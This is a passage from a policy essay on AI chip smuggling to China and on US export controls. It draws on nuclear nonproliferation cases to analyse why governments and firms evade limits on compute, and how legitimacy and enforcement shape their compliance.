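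Trade statistics also point to possible smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap of about $3 billion, but so could differences in how the two countries classify goods or record their origin. Customs totals also don't show which chips were in the servers. Still, together with the indictments, the gap makes it hard to believe that smuggling was trivial.

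### Who evaded, and for what?

Most of the known defendants work in the computer trade. On 1 October 2026, American authorities arrested Greg Lui, who owns a small computer company in California, on charges of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million to China. The top federal prosecutor in Los Angeles promised to pursue people "who put our national security at risk for profit" (Los Angeles Times, *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China*, 2026). In August, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager and employees of Super Micro, in a case involving 130 advanced servers (China Economic Review, *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China*, 2026). A Super Micro co-founder charged by American authorities in March has pleaded not guilty.

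Smuggling chips could be very profitable. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips may sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Lui allegedly bought 27 servers for about $7.6 million in one order, and reselling them at that mark-up would have brought in an extra $3.8 million to $7.6 million before other costs.

The buyers' motives are less certain, but ordinary business need would explain most of what is known. China's leading AI developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek, still rely mainly on Nvidia chips, according to Blablová and Rahman's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. This reliance shows why a market for smuggled chips exists, though it does not mean these companies bought from it. Epoch AI's list of alleged deals includes a $120 million order for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances and a student with six chips.

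The best evidence of a state buyer is the Lui indictment, which according to the Los Angeles Times alleges sales to the Chinese government. Bloomberg's account, republished by NDTV Profit as *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*, mentions only buyers in China. Even a government buyer could want the servers for civilian work. BIS justifies its rule by the danger that advanced AI will help an adversary develop weapons of mass destruction and carry out cyberattacks, but that justification isn't evidence of who smuggled the chips. Nobody has published private records of Chinese leaders discussing the matter.

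Buyers' responses to legal alternatives are a better clue to their motives. In July 2025 the United States again allowed sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall. Renting compute abroad also flourished while it appeared to be lawful. These responses suggest that the buyers needed compute, since a buyer that wanted to defy American rules would have no reason to switch to a legal source.

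China's government behaved differently from its companies. After Washington lifted the H20 ban, Beijing imposed its own restrictions on importing the chip. A government that only wanted as much compute as possible would have let the chips in. Beijing may have feared depending on a supplier that could cut it off again, wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers, or felt insulted by an offer of second-rate goods. Any of these would explain the restrictions, so they show only that the government's motive differed from the companies' need for chips.

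### Four kinds of actor

The condition for nuclear cheating, V + G > q × P, weighs security and grievance against the chance of detection and the penalty. Applied to a company with no enemies and no interest in its country's status, it would predict perfect compliance, which the smuggling cases contradict. It needs another term for economic value, E:

V + G + E > q × P

| Actor | Main reason to evade | Closest nuclear case | Likely conduct | Remedy |
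|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power rival | V | India after China's 1964 test | Evades supplier controls and builds its own industry | Mutual limits |
| Threatened middle power | V | South Korea in the 1970s | Evades if it doubts its ally | Security assurances |
| Aggrieved state with no threat | G and E | Egypt after 1979 | Complains, mostly complies, resists new duties | Shared access |
| Profit-seeking firm | E | The A. Q. Khan network | Sells whenever the profit exceeds the risk | Policing |

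America can threaten China, the great-power rival in question, with only limited penalties, because it already withholds its best chips from China and China can retaliate. IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation* reports that when the November rule came out, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called it economic coercion and promised "necessary measures". The controls may also increase V, since a government told it must not have a technology because of its military uses will probably conclude that the technology matters for its defence.

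No ally is strong enough to protect China from the United States, so an outside guarantee would not help. China's security needs depend largely on what the United States has, and mutual limits are the only remedy in the table that changes what the United States has. Kaplow argues that a clean record reassures other states only when inspectors would have caught cheating. If that is right, a mutual limit on compute that neither side could check would do little to reduce V. Scher and colleagues accept this, and their proposed agreement would give the United States and China independent means of verifying each other's compliance.

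None of the prominent smuggling cases involves a threatened middle power, so evasion by such a state is so far mostly hypothetical. The South Korean precedent suggests that it is more likely to evade when its protector seems to be leaving than when its enemy acquires new equipment. An ally could promise to defend the state's networks or to give it compute in an emergency. But it is often unclear who carried out a cyberattack, which gives the ally an excuse to do nothing, and an ally that lends compute from its own data centres can switch it off. Libya's fate after 2003 would also make any government cautious about giving up a capability in exchange for a promise.

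The new licence rule is a small test of how unthreatened states react to unequal treatment. Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said "We will comply" and that the government was tightening controls, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. Singapore offered to help American officials carry out checks. Indonesia said it was reviewing the measure and was open to "technical dialogue", according to CNA's *US AI chip export curbs*. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) criticises Washington for grouping Brazil with four Southeast Asian hubs without explanation, and speculates that a project at the port of Pecém was the reason.

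These reactions fit the Egyptian pattern of complaint without cheating, but they cover only about the first two weeks. BIS had also warned that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions and worse treatment under its export rules, so polite reactions don't rule out resentment. The Singaporean talks show what shared access might involve. The two governments agreed to work on arrangements for "trusted access" to American technology, and Singapore offered inspections. Singapore could give the United States a higher q in return for a lower E, without any change in Singapore's formal status.

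The threat of punishment is most useful against firms. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that a quarter of smuggled compute has come to light, though the chance of catching a particular person could be quite different. If a seller expects a one-in-four chance of being caught, the penalty has to be worth more than four times what it would gain to deter it. For the order of 27 servers, that means a penalty worth about $15 million to $30 million. Lui could face more than 20 years in prison, which most people would consider worse. But a buyer in China faces almost no penalty under Chinese law, so policing works mainly on sellers within reach of American, Taiwanese or other co-operating courts.

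A seller's motive also shows little about the buyer's. Khan's network sold centrifuges to Libya for money, while Gaddafi wanted them for prestige and protection. If a chip smuggler supplied an army, arresting him would remove one source of chips, but the army would still have the same reasons for wanting them.

### How compute differs from the bomb

A country can give up nuclear weapons and still run nuclear power stations. But the same AI chips can train a medical model or a military one, so limits aimed at military models also restrict medical ones. BIS has tried to separate the uses by exempting systems that recommend products or videos, but most other commercial AI work has no such exemption. Part of the cost of exclusion is therefore lost economic growth. Malaysia approved data-centre and cloud projects worth 123.5 billion ringgit in the first nine months of 2026, more than a third of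 all its approved investment. In the worst case considered by the Malaysian bank CIMB, the new rule would reduce the country's economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. That loss would be noticeable but not a crisis, and some of it depends on the bank's assumption that data centres would be disrupted for six months.

Private companies own most compute, whereas governments ran the nuclear programmes of Iraq, Iran and North Korea. A government may not know where its companies' chips are. Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue, but only 1 percent of the chips are used there, because most go straight to other countries. If a chip went missing under a treaty, inspectors would struggle to tell whether the state had cheated, a company had deceived the state, or officials had chosen not to look. A treaty could hold each state responsible for its companies, as the NPT holds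 states responsible for all nuclear material on their territory, but that would place a heavy burden on trading hubs such as Singapore.

Chips also lose their value much faster than plutonium, which can still go into a bomb if it was made in the 1990s. According to Epoch AI, new AI computing capacity doubles about every nine months. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips amounted to 660,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3 percent of the world's total, at the end of 2025. If the total grew at that pace, the same chips would be about 1.2 percent of it a year later. A government that wants to keep up with a rival must therefore keep smuggling, and investigators get another chance to catch it each year. If the chance of detection were 25 percent each year, it would be 68 percent over four years.

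Ageing chips help enforcement less if a government wants a particular capability rather than parity. Scher and colleagues point out that better algorithms and data let developers train more capable models with the same compute, so an old stock of chips can do more every year even as it falls behind a rival's. A compute limit that is safe when a treaty is signed may therefore become too loose later, and tightening it would take away something states had been allowed to do. The NPT's ban on nuclear weapons has not needed such tightening.

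The military value of compute is harder to judge than that of a bomb. Saddam Hussein could say what he wanted one nuclear weapon for, and Israel would have understood the threat, but no government can say with similar confidence how many chips would deter an invasion. This uncertainty could make V smaller, because leaders are less likely to risk sanctions for an unclear benefit, or larger, if they fear falling permanently behind. Scher and colleagues warn that AI could undermine strategic deterrence and encourage a first strike, and a leader who believed that would have good reason to cheat without waiting for evidence. The nuclear cases are of limited help here because by 1970 everybody knew what the weapon could do.

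The categories also differ in that BIS can add a country to its list or remove it whenever it likes, whereas no country can move up a class under the NPT. This gives an excluded government a reason to co-operate, because it might earn better treatment, but also a reason to distrust its present position. The BIS categories do not simply follow alliances either. Israel's exemption from nuclear rules angers many other governments, but according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), Israeli chip designers cannot qualify as "authorized" under the new rule, though BIS may already have approved some individually.

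### Is grievance a stronger motive for compute?

Economic loss and unfairness are easy to confuse. A limit that applied equally to every country would cost Malaysia growth without treating it unfairly, while a rule that insulted Malaysia but let it buy every chip it wanted would be unfair without costing it much. The American rule does both. An American-owned data centre in Malaysia is exempt from the destination licence, while a Malaysian-owned one next door is not. The United States also approved 879,000 chips for companies in China, the country from which it is trying to keep advanced compute. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that the head of BIS had pressed staff to speed up such approvals. Officials in Jakarta could fairly ask why their companies now need permission as well. (The approvals for China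 covered only the H200 and AMD's equivalent, which are not the newest chips.)

Economic loss can make grievance matter more even if governments are no angrier than they were about the NPT. In an invented example, a state has no enemies, so V is 0, while G is 2 and the expected penalty q × P is 7. A bomb has little economic value, so E is close to 0 and the state complies by a wide margin, as Egypt seems to have done. If being shut out of compute makes evasion worth another 6, the total is 8 and the state evades. Removing the unfairness would lower the total to 6, as would giving the state enough access to reduce E to 4, and in either case the state would comply.

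People who expect security to dominate can reply that small trading states are not the ones that matter. Scher and colleagues argue that a coalition led by the United States and China could use security, access to AI infrastructure and, where necessary, sanctions to bring in nearly all other states, and could suppress AI development in any that stayed out. On this view, success depends mainly on whether the two great powers trust each other to comply, which a fairer rule for Brazil would not affect. The nuclear record supports this view well, because the most resentful states without serious enemies either stayed out of the treaty or kept its rules. Its supporters can also point out that China's objections sound like those of a state facing a rival, and that equal rights for Malaysia would not satisfy China.

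The case for legitimacy depends on enforcement. Tannenwald and Knopf's argument that aggrieved governments withhold help was about nuclear weapons, but it applies more strongly to compute. American officials cannot inspect a warehouse in Johor or Jakarta without local permission, and most diverted chips seem to have passed through countries that did not want them. If those governments search less carefully, q falls for every smuggler. Slow customs checks would not look like defiance and might not even be deliberate.

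The diffusion rule also suggests that a limit lacking legitimacy could be abandoned without anyone cheating on it. The United States dropped the rule's three tiers within four months of issuing them, amid protests from its own partners. The NPT's two tiers have lasted more than fifty years, partly because most members also gained security from their neighbours' promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. An export rule offers the countries it restricts no comparable promise in return, so they have less reason to want it to survive.

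How much consent a compute regime needs will depend partly on where else countries can buy chips. Most countries now have to accept American terms because Chinese hardware, though improving, still faces major bottlenecks, as Blablová and Rahman explain. If China begins to export competitive chips in large numbers, a government that Washington has offended will be able to buy from Beijing without smuggling. American threats to withhold chips would then be less effective, and resentment over unfair treatment, which had led only to complaints, could start to influence which supplier countries choose.
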